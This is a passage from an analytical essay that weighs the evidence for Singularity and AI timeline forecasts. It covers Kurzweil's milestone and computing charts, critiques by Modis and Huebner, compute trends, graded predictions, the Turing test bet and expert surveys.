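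The prediction error is the best of his examples, because researchers can compute it after every small change. Researchers could learn a great deal about a finished system from the relativity test, but almost nothing about which small change to make next, which is what practice requires. Patel himself offered a counterexample when he said that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of unsolved questions in mathematics, but "it can't be my video editor". Excelling where answers can be checked while failing at an ordinary job is what Cunningham and colleagues mean by narrow progress. Patel answers that GPT-6, though narrow, does nearly everything far better than GPT-3 did, so uneven progress still improves overall ability. That is true of the past few years, when developers were also rapidly adding computing power and human-made data.

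Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared text collections and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that the data had done more than the designs to improve pre-training. Most of the improvement came from better filtering and better synthetic text, which is text that machines generate for training. AI researchers can do both jobs without expertise in other subjects, such as medicine or law, so Patel reasons that an automated researcher could do them too.

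The study supports him against Wu on pre-training, but it is less clear whether it supports a date of 2030. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that filtering is a one-time gain, since a collection of text contains a limited amount of rubbish to remove. They see more room for gains in the later stages of training, where a model practises tasks in artificial environments that score its attempts. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how well this works for code and mathematics, where checking an answer is easier than finding it, and reports the view that AI will probably need new methods to learn as much from a few examples as people do. Patel expects automated engineers to build tens of thousands of times more practice environments than exist today, but for most jobs somebody would first have to work out how to score a model's attempts.

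## Long-run technology data and the shape of the curve

Theory does not settle whether technological advances speed up later ones enough for progress to keep accelerating, so both sides appeal to history. Kurzweil's evidence for acceleration comes mainly from two charts. One shows major events since the origin of the universe occurring at ever shorter intervals. The other shows how much computation $1,000 would buy at different times in the twentieth century.

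### The milestone chart

Kurzweil took lists of turning points, such as the first cells, the first cities and the printing press. For each event, he plotted how long ago it happened against the time until the next event, using logarithmic axes on which each step is a tenfold increase. The points lie close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present, and he found the same pattern in 15 lists that he described as independent.

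A line like this means each gap is a roughly fixed fraction of the time left until the present. If the fraction is a half, an event 1,000 years ago is followed by others 500, 250 and 125 years ago, and so on, with infinitely many events crowded just before today. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly objected that this crowding occurs at whatever date the chart is drawn. He wrote that Benjamin Franklin would have found a singularity in 1800. Kurzweil's line stopped about thirty years before the present, and when the blogger Kevin Drum extended it, the line implied that the singularity had already arrived.

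Kelly did not test his claim about Franklin, but anyone can with the 14 milestones that the physicist Theodore Modis lists in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026). The table gives the gap after each of six milestones as a share of the time from that milestone to the observer.

| Milestone | Years until the next one | Share, seen from 2000 | Share, seen from 1800 |
|---|---|---|---|
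| Control of fire | 400,000 | 57% | 57% |
| Earliest rock art | 29,930 | 75% | 75% |
| First cities, agriculture | 4,620 | 46% | 47% |
| Wheel, writing | 2,914 | 53% | 56% |
| Classical thought | 1,121 | 44% | 48% |
| Zero, decimals | 928 | 66% | 76% |

The shares hardly change, so Kelly was right. An observer in 1800 would have drawn nearly the same line, ending in 1800. Fading memory could also produce such a line, because historians tend to list recent events one by one and lump old ones together. On the chart, this effect would look the same as real acceleration.

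Kurzweil replied that Drum's extension was "utterly invalid" because a logarithmic axis of time before the present cannot extend into the future. He said he had meant the chart to show only that change had sped up in the past. He wrote that forecasters may extend a straight line only if the time axis is linear, and must then check that new technologies will be available to keep the trend going. A reply in Washington Monthly's *the singularity* (2005), evidently also by Kurzweil, mentions a chart with a linear time axis, which shows how long inventions from the telephone to the mobile phone took to reach mass use.

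This is a fair answer to Drum, but it means the milestone chart provides no evidence for 2045 or any other date. Few people would dispute the modest claim that remains, which is that the gaps between milestones have shortened. Tens of thousands of years passed between the first rock art and the first cities, and about half a century between the transistor and the Internet.

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil wrote that the rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will contain roughly 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000. Steady doubling gives about 14,800 years; his figure is higher because he assumes that the doubling itself speeds up. By 2026, progress should have been about six times as fast as in 2000, but nobody can check this because progress in general has no unit.

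The 15 lists are not independent either. Modis, who had collected them for his own research, explained where they came from in *The Singularity Myth* (2006). One consisted of his own guesses. The biochemist Paul Boyer had supplied another without dates, which Modis filled in, and a third came from a biology professor's class assignment. Kurzweil's fifteenth list was the average of thirteen of the others. Only the astronomer Carl Sagan's list covered the whole period from the big bang to the Internet and came with its own dates. The acceleration also may not go back to the big bang, since Korotayev (2024) found in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* that the growth of complexity slowed during the universe's first few billion years.

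### Exponential or S-curve

Modis accepts that change has accelerated but thinks the acceleration is ending. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he grouped 302 dates from thirteen lists into 28 milestones. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one, and he assumed that all 28 were equally important. A milestone with half as long until the next one therefore adds twice the complexity. He then fitted an exponential and the bell-shaped growth rate of an S-curve to the results.

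The S-curve fitted somewhat better than the exponential, with a confidence level of 70% against 30%, though Modis warned that these figures left out several sources of error. The exponential put the next milestone 13 years after 1995, and the S-curve put it 38 years after. The twentieth century matters most for choosing between the two curves, and for that period Modis relied largely on his own list because most of the others neglected it. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* describes the same data as compatible with either half an S-curve or a run-up to a singularity.

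An invented example shows why we can conclude so little from such data. The three quantities below all start at 1 and double every period at first, but two of them have ceilings.

| Period | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 | S-curve, ceiling 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 | 16.0 |
| 6 | 64 | 60.2 | 64.0 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 256 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 31,728 |
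| 20 | 1,048,576 | 999 | 511,856 |

At period 6, the lower S-curve is only 6% below the exponential, a difference that a 10% measurement error would hide. By period 20, the exponential is a thousand times higher than that S-curve. In this example, the percentage by which an S-curve falls below the exponential is about the percentage of its ceiling it has reached, so detecting a ceiling early requires very accurate data. Early data also don't identify the ceiling, so a forecaster who fits an S-curve to them is guessing where growth will stop, just as Kurzweil is guessing that it won't stop soon.

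Forecasters have also made the opposite mistake. In 1909, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling of coal extraction and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest (Fisher and Severini, 2025, *Making AI Inevitable*). Coal output soon stopped doubling at that rate.

### The milestones that failed to appear

In an update of his *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2020) reported that the exponential had predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had appeared. The S-curve had predicted the next one for about 2033. Modis (2013) had already pointed out in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that, on an exponential trend, 2025 alone would contain more milestones than the whole twentieth century.

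These failures refute the exponential that Modis fitted, which differs from Kurzweil's. In Modis's version, each gap between milestones is a little under half as long as the one before. The gaps of 13.4, 6.3 and 3.0 years and all later gaps add up to about 25 years, so infinitely many milestones would have occurred by about 2020. That is hyperbolic growth in calendar time. Kurzweil's gaps halve once a decade, or somewhat faster, and never reach zero.

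Modis's own forecast has not held up well either. In his 2026 paper, he counts artificial intelligence as a milestone and dates it to 2023, ten years earlier than the S-curve predicted. His estimate of AI's contribution has also risen. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Complexity*, Modis (2023) expected AI to add somewhat less complexity than the Internet. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) called the two comparable in importance, and in 2026 he expected AI to add more complexity than the Internet.

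In the 2026 paper, Modis places the peak of complexity at about the present and the next milestone around 2050. But since the Industrial Revolution the gaps in his list have been 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, and nowhere in the list is a gap longer than the one before it. The decline therefore lies entirely in the part of the curve that he extrapolated. As support he cites an R² of 0.98, a common measure of how well a curve fits. In 2006 he had criticised Kurzweil for relying on the same measure, showing that a poor fit can score a perfect 1. (He now adds two further checks on the fit.)

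He suggests that the slowdown follows from population growth. The yearly increase in world population peaked in 1997, and innovation would peak about 25 years later, when the people born at that time have grown up. This is plausible as long as people do the inventing, but it would fail if automated researchers replaced them, as recent forecasts assume they will.

### The missing knee

Kurzweil says several trends are now near the "knee" of the curve. Modis showed that the knee's position depends on the scale of the axes. He drew one exponential four times with different vertical scales, and the apparent knee moved from time 70 to time 7. Unlike an exponential, an S-curve has landmarks, namely its midpoint and its ceiling.

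Kurzweil concedes that an exponential "looks the same everywhere", but argues that its effects differ along the curve. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists took an interest. The Internet's growth from 10 million to 80 million took the same number of doublings and changed daily life. This is true, but the argument replaces the knee of the curve with a threshold, the size at which a technology starts to matter. Forecasters have to work out that size separately for each technology and cannot derive it from the shape of the curve.

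Modis still used the knee in his analysis after showing that it is arbitrary. He judged by eye where growth had become explosive in world population, American oil production and Moore's law, and found that the knee lay between 3% and 28% of the eventual ceiling. He concluded that a quantity at its knee has less than a hundredfold growth left. He expected the number of transistors on a chip to grow by a further factor of less than 32. Nvidia's Blackwell processor of 2024 has 208 billion transistors on two joined pieces of silicon, more than a hundred times the 1.7 billion on Intel's largest processor of 2006.

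The same method, applied to the milestones, predicted a new one every half-year by about 2020 and a slowdown only after that. The milestones missing in 2008, 2015 and 2018 are therefore evidence against this S-curve too. Growth does eventually level off, as critics say, but Modis's record shows how hard it is to predict when.

### Huebner's count of inventions

The physicist Jonathan Huebner argued that the rate of innovation per person peaked long ago. He reasoned that if every invention makes the next one easier, the average person should become more inventive over time. He tested this in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (Huebner, 2005), using 7,198 events since the Dark Ages from a published history of science and technology. He divided the number of events per year by world population and fitted a modified bell curve, which peaked in 1873. By his estimate, technology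 had reached 85% of its economic limit, the point beyond which further inventions would not be worth their cost.

Huebner also found that patents granted to Americans per head peaked in 1916. However, Reason (2005) pointed out that the rate, which had halved by 1985, was back at 75% of its peak by 1999.

In Adler's *Entering a dark age of innovation* (2005), Kurzweil dismissed the list of events as arbitrary. His own milestone chart is open to the same complaint, since it also depends on what chroniclers thought worth recording. In the same article, Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, proposed tracking measurable capabilities such as transport speed and the cost of computation. John Smart, who studies accelerating change, argued that much innovation now happens inside computers, where historians overlook it. A modern car, for example, depends on a great deal of automated design.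 Huebner answered that an innovation historians don't notice is probably minor.

Dividing by population causes a bigger problem, because a forecast of when a technology will arrive depends on how much people invent in total. Huebner acknowledges that the twentieth century produced more innovations than the nineteenth. His fitted formula gives roughly 22 events in 1873, when the world population was about 1.35 billion, and 36 in 2000, when it was about 6.1 billion, so the yearly total rose even though the rate per person fell.

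The 85% figure is weaker still, because Huebner got it by assuming that innovation follows a bell curve and calculating how much of the curve remained. He also allowed that the limit might lie in the human brain rather than in technology, and listed artificial intelligence among the inventions that might raise the rate of innovation again. His data therefore can't rule out an AI-driven Singularity, though they count against the idea that knowledge makes people steadily more inventive.

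### Computation per dollar

Kurzweil's computing chart is better evidence because anyone can measure a machine's speed and look up its price. Engineers could refute the trend by showing that growth had stayed well below the curve for many years and that no new type of hardware had restored it.

From 2000 onward, Kurzweil changes his unit of calculation. He assumes that machines will do the simple calculations that neural networks need, which he takes to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. By his reckoning, that factor makes a difference of about six years. A hundredfold shortfall in ordinary calculations therefore does not necessarily prove his forecast wrong.

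Kurzweil responds to the objection that growth will hit a ceiling by arguing that a new type of hardware takes over when an old one stalls. He contrasts computing, which keeps gaining better design tools, with rabbits in a new habitat, which run out of food. He expects no overall limit to constrain computing this century. Fisher and Severini call this pattern a "cascade of S-curves", each steeper than the last, and regard it as a belief about history more than a technical finding.

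Modis accepts that S-curves can follow one another, but in *there will be no singularity extended* (2011) he argued that slow periods separate them. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil also pointed to charts in which growth levels off before a new technology speeds it up again, so they disagree mainly about how long the pauses last. Even a short pause matters for a forecast that depends on a doubling every nine months.

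Modis also objected to Kurzweil's double exponential. He said Kurzweil finds it only when he divides performance by price, which combines two trends that can end separately. If performance doubles every two years while the price halves every two years, performance per dollar doubles every year. Once the price stops falling, the doubling time rises to two years.

Later measurements show a slowdown of about that size. AI Impacts estimated in the 2010s that computing power per dollar had grown tenfold roughly every four years over the previous quarter-century, but that at the pace of the most recent six to eight years, the same gain would take 10 to 16 years. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu examined 470 graphics processors (the chips that run most AI) released between 2006 and 2021 in *Trends in GPU Price-Performance*, a 2022 analysis for Epoch AI. Performance per dollar doubled about every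 two and a half years across the whole set, and about every two years for the processors AI researchers used.

Kurzweil's 2001 formula gives almost 15 doublings for those fifteen years, a gain of about 26,500 times. A doubling every two and a half years gives six doublings, a gain of 64 times. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Kurzweil, because Hobbhahn and Besiroglu followed one type of hardware and he argues that switching to new types sustains the growth. Special circuits for low-precision arithmetic, which chip makers began adding in 2017, give AI programs roughly another tenfold gain. Even with that included, the gain in performance per dollar is about one-fortieth of what he predicted.

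The slower rate delays the 2045 date by decades. Kurzweil's calculation requires 33 doublings after 1,000 dollars buys the equivalent of one brain. If that happened in 2023, as his essay predicted, doubling every two years would complete the 33 doublings in 2089, and doubling every two and a half years would complete them in about 2105. Kurzweil forecast in The Christian Science Monitor's *Expect exponential progress* in 2008 that computing for the same cost would improve a billionfold within 25 years. Doubling every two and a half years would improve it about a thousandfold in that time.

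### Training compute and better algorithms

Kurzweil's chart holds the budget at 1,000 dollars, whereas AI developers have greatly increased their spending each year. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues found that the total computation used to train notable AI systems doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months after that, which is a fourfold increase each year. Cheaper computation alone would have raised the total by only about a third each year. The remaining factor of about three came mainly from developers using more chips and running them for longer.

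Software improved too. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. This rate is close to the yearly tripling of efficiency that Cunningham and colleagues assumed in their model of self-improvement.

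If training computation grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, their combined growth is twelvefold a year. At that rate, the ten-billionfold gain that Kurzweil needs would take just over nine years instead of 66 or more. Forecasters who count everything that goes into training can therefore expect rapid progress even though chips are behind his schedule.

The two figures measure different things, however. Kurzweil's forecast requires computing so cheap that the world can afford the equivalent of a billion humanities, and a single expensive training run doesn't make it that cheap. The budget also can't keep growing at this pace for long, because spending that triples every year grows 59,000-fold in a decade. The algorithmic estimate comes from tests of how well models predict text, and gains there may not carry over equally to other work.

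### More researchers for the same growth

Even where a curve stayed exponential, it may not have done so for the reason Kurzweil gave. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared growth with the research effort behind it. They adjusted research spending for wages to estimate how many researchers it would employ. By this measure, doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

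The economists define research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. Suppose 100 researchers improve chips by 40% a year, or 0.4 percentage points each. If 1,800 researchers later achieve the same 40%, each contributes about 0.02 points, an eighteenth as much, but the curve on Kurzweil's chart looks the same. The economists found similar declines for research on crop yields and medicine. Across the American economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years, so the country had to double its research effort that often to keep growth steady.

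These results count against one of the two feedbacks in Kurzweil's mechanism, in which better tools speed up further progress. Chip designers had far better computers and design software in 2014 than in 1971, but their productivity fell, so the better tools did not make up for the harder problems. His other feedback, in which success attracts more resources, did operate and kept the curve going.

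Research effort had to grow about 7% a year to sustain Moore's law. Population growth is slowing, so the number of human researchers cannot rise that fast indefinitely. Automated researchers could make up the difference if companies can run enough of them. The number needed depends on whether AI research gets harder as quickly as chip design did.

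## Scored predictions and expert surveys

Any date for when companies will have automated researchers rests partly on a forecaster's judgement, because it can't be read off a chart of past technology. Critics can test that judgement by grading old predictions and by comparing the forecaster's dates with those of other informed people. Kurzweil's predictions are easier to grade than most forecasters'. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* makes predictions for 2009 and 2019, mostly about everyday devices and habits that anyone could check when the year came.

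### Kurzweil's marks

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 and marked 115 as correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. The 86% accuracy he claims includes both the correct and the essentially correct predictions. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he had earlier counted only 108 predictions and rated 89 as correct and 13 as essentially correct, a combined 94%.

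He calls a prediction "essentially correct" if it was late but likely to come true within a year or two. For example, he had predicted a supercomputer capable of 20 quadrillion calculations per second by 2009, and IBM was building one that would start work in 2012. He argues that his critics said he was wrong by decades or centuries, not by a few years. That is a reasonable reply to someone who thinks human-level AI will never come, but not to a critic who disputes only the date. The supercomputer took thirteen years from the book's publication instead of ten. If his 2005 forecast of a Singularity in 2045 slipped by the same proportion, the Singularity would come in 2057.

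Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, organised an independent grading of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and reported it in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). He split the predictions into 172 statements and recruited volunteers from the forum LessWrong and a Reddit group about the future. Neither group was an especially hostile audience. Eighteen people volunteered, and nine of them took part. Each worked through the statements in a random order and rated them from 1 (true) to 5 (false). Armstrong told them to count a prediction as true only if it would have been useful to someone making plans in 1999, and to give no credit for ambiguity. Obvious predictions still earned full marks. He also extended the deadline for the predictions to the end of 2011.

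He repeated the exercise in 2020 for the 2019 predictions, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* lists the results. In the table, Kurzweil's percentages are shares of his predictions, while the others are shares of individual ratings (531 for 2009 and 3,078 for 2019).

| | Kurzweil on 2009 | Volunteers on 2009 | Volunteers on 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 147 | 172 | 105 |
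| Graders | himself | 9 | 34 |
| Correct or true | 78% | 27% | 12% |
| Essentially correct | 8% | – | – |
| Partially correct or weakly true | 12% | 15% | 12% |
| Cannot decide | – | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | – | 14% | 15% |
| Wrong or false | 2% | 32% | 52% |

The volunteers found 42% of the statements for 2009 true or weakly true. A second group, on Youtopia, a website that gives volunteers points for good works, put the figure at 30%. Its members chose which statements to grade, so their result is less reliable.

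### One prediction, three grades

Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 cables would be disappearing, and that pointing devices, microphones, displays, printers and the occasional keyboard would communicate by short-range wireless. He marked this prediction correct, pointing out that he had not said all cables would be gone and that wireless printers and Bluetooth devices were spreading.

Before recruiting anyone, Armstrong had graded ten predictions himself, including this one. His office was full of cables, but wireless parts had become more common, so he called it weakly true. Another reader went through the five components one at a time. Microphones were mostly wireless, displays almost never were, and mice, printers and keyboards were still more often wired. The reader therefore thought the prediction was not even "mostly right".

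They largely agree about what was on people's desks but disagree about what Kurzweil predicted, because one of his sentences describes a trend ("are disappearing") and the next describes a state of affairs. If the two sentences are graded separately, the first is true and the second is mostly false.

Kurzweil's and Armstrong's scores differed more on a prediction about dictation. Kurzweil had written that people would create most text by speaking to a computer, which would transcribe far more accurately than a human typist. He conceded that this was not yet so, but rated the prediction "partially correct" because a popular dictation app had come out in December 2009. Armstrong marked it false because he found both halves wrong.

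Lateness explains little of the difference between Kurzweil's score of 86% and the volunteers' 42%. Removing the "essentially correct" predictions only lowers his score to 78%, and the volunteers also allowed him two extra years. Most of the difference comes from how generously a grader reads words like "common". Kurzweil, for example, cited a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets as evidence that people commonly wore computers in their clothing.

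Scores also depend on how a grader divides up the text. In a comment on *Assessing Kurzweil*, one of the volunteers recalled a prediction that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, while local roads would still be mostly conventional. The volunteer had marked the first part false and the second true, so Kurzweil got half marks even though the intelligent roads did not exist. Splitting can also lower his score. If three statements presuppose a fourth that is false, all four are marked wrong because of one mistake.

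A score of 42% is harder to achieve than a coin toss would suggest, because a specific statement about the future has many more ways to be false than to be true. Judging whether 42% is good would require other people's predictions from 1999, graded in the same way. The nearest comparison is a review of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, which Holden Karnofsky summarised on his blog, Cold Takes. He called their record "mediocre" but not "hopeless". Armstrong came to a similar view of Kurzweil as a forecaster, but thought him very poor at assessing himself.

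### Early or wrong

The 2019 predictions did much worse, with only 24% rated true or weakly true. All 34 graders agreed that five statements were false, and all five concerned virtual reality, such as a fully convincing artificial sense of touch. The graders gave the highest marks to the predictions that an underclass would still be a problem and that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption and still worry about privacy.

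A commenter on Armstrong's first results noticed that Kurzweil had been too optimistic about hardware and biology but more accurate about software. Carbon nanotube chips did not arrive, while speech recognition, machine translation and the wide use of neural networks did, some only just in time. This fits poorly with Kurzweil's theory that the price of computing is what can be forecast.

Two other predictions, that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely, were false in 2019 but came true in 2020, when the pandemic led people to adopt technology that had been available for years. Much of what the volunteers graded was this kind of adoption, so Kurzweil's low marks are better evidence about how fast people adopt inventions than about how fast laboratories produce them.

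Some of his defenders think he is right about what will happen but wrong about when. They say his predictions for 2009 had largely come true by 2019. If he is always ten years early, human-level AI arrives in 2039 and the Singularity in 2055. But if everything takes twice as long as he expects, counting from the books in which he first gave the dates, they arrive in 2059 and 2085. Grades for two years can't distinguish between these possibilities. They are also little help in judging the 2029 prediction, towards which much outside opinion has moved.

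### The Turing test bet

In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitch Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. They put up $20,000, which will go with interest to the winner's chosen charity. In 2025 two cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, reported that a language model had passed a Turing test, but their test was much easier than the one in the bet.

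In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had each participant chat with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes and then say which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, participants picked it as the person 73% of the time. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1, given the same instructions, 56% of the time, which was not significantly different from chance.

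The rules of the bet, which Kurzweil (2002) set out in *A wager on the Turing test*, are far stricter. Three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three people, for two hours apiece. That makes 24 hours of interviews for a single trial, and a session consists of at least three trials. The computer has to pass two tests:

- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
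- Each judge also ranks the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three people.

A three-person committee chooses the judges and writes detailed procedures to prevent cheating. Kurzweil and Kapor, or their representatives, each have a seat on it, and they choose the third member together.

A model that could still fool each judge 73% of the time after two hours would fool at least two of the three in about 82% of trials, so it would have a realistic chance of winning the bet. But nobody can infer a two-hour rate from a five-minute one, because a judge with two hours can return to earlier answers, look for contradictions and try puzzles. Jones and Bergen's other results also suggest that success in a short chat depends more on a system's manner than on its ability. ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that mostly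 turns the user's statements into questions, convinced 23% of participants that it was human, while GPT-4o, a far more capable system used as a baseline, convinced 21%.

Kurzweil himself has been strict about what counts as passing the Turing test. In 2014 the University of Reading announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), from the foundation that administers the bet, reports that he found it lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims. Such claims still appear. The headline of Rao (2026), *AI has passed the Turing test*, is true of short tests but has no bearing on the bet.

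Outside forecasters now favour Kurzweil. In *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, Barnett (2020) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus whether a machine would pass under the rules of the bet. By October 2025, the 525 people who had answered put the chance at 85%. If they are right, Kurzweil will have named the date about three decades in advance, a more impressive success than any in Armstrong's gradings. It would be less informative about his 2045 date for the Singularity, because he expected a machine that could pass to have general human-level intelligence, and the language models of 2025 got partway to passing without it.

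Kurzweil says his vision would still be "essentially correct" if he lost because a computer failed the test in 2029 but passed it in 2033. This happens to a computer character in a film he made.

### Dates within a lifetime

Critics attribute optimistic dates to wishful thinking. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, collected her colleagues' predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers. According to Rodney Brooks, another colleague, each chose a date near their own seventieth birthday. Kevin Kelly turned this into the "Maes-Garreau law", named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. According to the law, people predict that a wonderful technology will arrive just in time for them to benefit from it.

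Kurzweil looks like a good example. He was born in 1948, so he would be 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045, and he has co-written a health book subtitled *Live Long Enough to Live Forever*. I. J. Good, who expected an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the century, was 84 in 2000. But Marvin Minsky, who said in 1970 that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away, was only 51 at the end of that range.

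Armstrong and Sotala tested the law in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). They took 95 dated predictions of human-level AI from a collection of 257 AI predictions and compared each date with the forecaster's life expectancy. The law failed because the dates fell well before and well after the expected end of the forecaster's life, without clustering around it.

They did find that experts and non-experts alike most often predicted human-level AI in 15 to 25 years, and that failed predictions looked much the same as current ones. A predicted date that stays twenty years away is a worse sign than wishful thinking, because it suggests that forecasters have no information about timing. Kurzweil is an exception, since he predicted 2029 when it was thirty years away and still predicts it now that it is three years away.

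### The sceptics' record

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) gives examples of overconfident AI forecasts. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon said that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The roboticist Hans Moravec expected humanlike computers by around 2010.

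The archive classifies each prediction as falsified or still open. It has no category for predictions that came true, or for people who wrongly said that something would not happen. It therefore can't show how often AI forecasters are right, or whether sceptics do better.

Some sceptics did better, but not all. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who attacked the claims of AI researchers in the 1960s, was nearer the truth than the scientists who planned the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where the field got its name. But the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that a program able to beat everyone at chess would need general intelligence. In 1997 Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion.

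Hofstadter was a well-known critic of Kurzweil for years. In a 2023 interview he said that he had thought human-level machine intelligence was too far off to worry about, and that recent systems had made some of his core beliefs collapse. His reversal carries some weight because he had argued the opposite for so long and took no pleasure in changing his mind. But it doesn't support any particular year, and famous sceptics get more attention when they change their minds than when they don't.

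Numerical forecasts made in advance give a fairer test. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict AI's score a year later on a set of competition mathematics problems. They expected about 13%, and the best system got 50%. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median answer was 2030 among specialists and 2035 among superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier questions. Two companies' systems reached a gold-medal score in July 2025.

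These errors are all in the same direction, and they weaken any argument that relies on most experts expecting longer timelines. However, the errors concern examinations, and a forecaster can be far too pessimistic about AI's performance on a mathematics test and still be right that a system that passes it can't do most people's jobs.

Early in 2026 the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, graded the predictions *AI 2027* had made for 2025. It judged that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the events the scenario described were on schedule. At 65% of the pace, the 33 months from publication to the end of 2027 would become about 51 months, ending around the middle of 2029.

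This is a self-assessment, like Kurzweil's, and the graders chose which measures to count, though they did publish a result unfavorable to them. The grading covers only the easy part of the scenario, in which people still do the research. Scoring predictions for 2025 can't test the scenario's distinctive claim, which is that progress will speed up sharply once AI systems take over the research.

### What the surveys asked

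The best-known survey of specialists took place in 2016. Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues wrote to researchers who had presented papers at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 of them, about a fifth, replied. The results appeared in 2017 as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*

Some respondents read a version of Good's argument, which said that if AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Of these respondents, 29% thought the argument was likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 21% gave it about even odds, and 50% thought it was unlikely or quite unlikely. So the specialists leaned against an intelligence explosion without dismissing it. They answered before large language models existed, and a tenfold speed-up is so large that someone could reject it and still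 expect AI to double the pace of progress.

The survey also asked how long it would take to get from human-level machines to machines vastly better than people at every profession. The median answer was a 10% chance within two years and a 50% chance within thirty. Kurzweil's gap of sixteen years falls between those figures, while the gap of about a year in *AI 2027* is shorter than both.

Small changes in wording had large effects on the forecasts. Respondents asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers gave even odds by 2061. Those asked about every occupation instead gave even odds by 2138. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the second date should not be later, yet it was 77 years later. Delays in adoption should not explain the gap, because the researchers had told everyone to consider what was feasible, not what employers would adopt.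 Respondents' answers also implied later dates when they were asked for the probability by a fixed year than when they were asked for the year matching a fixed probability.

AI Impacts has since repeated the question about tasks. The date for even odds was still about 2060 in the 2022 survey, then moved to 2047 in 2023 and to 2042 in the survey published in 2026. The 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023 shows how much the respondents' opinions follow the latest systems. It does not show that the newest date is the most accurate, though the specialists have had to correct their forecasts to earlier dates more than once.

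The Forecasting Research Institute reports a later date. In spring 2026 it asked its panel about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047. Both dates are conditional on such AI arriving before 2100, to which the panel gave a median chance of 80%. The experts' forecast therefore implies a 40% chance, half of 80%, that such AI arrives by 2050. News reports that give 2050 as the experts' date for human-level AI omit this condition. The Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

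Metaculus forecasters gave much earlier dates. As of July 2026, they expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The dates are about four years apart because the definitions differ. The weaker one requires an AI to pass a few tests of language and mathematics and play an old video game, while the stronger one adds a long Turing test and a robot that can assemble a model car.

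| Who answered | What they were dating | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Passing a short list of tests | 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Longer list, including robotics | 2032 |
| AI Impacts, published 2026 | Every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | Beating top professionals at all desk work, if before 2100 | 2047 |
| Expert panel, 2026 | The same | 2050 |
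| Conference authors, 2016 | Every task better and more cheaply | 2061 |
| Conference authors, 2016 | Every occupation better and more cheaply | 2138 |

The results also depend on who answers. People volunteer their free time to forecast AI on Metaculus, so those who think the subject is overblown are likely to stay away. Conference authors know the technology but have no special training in forecasting, and those with strong views may be more likely to complete a long questionnaire. In the 2016 survey, researchers from Asia gave even odds within 30 years and those from North America within 74, although they attended the same conferences.

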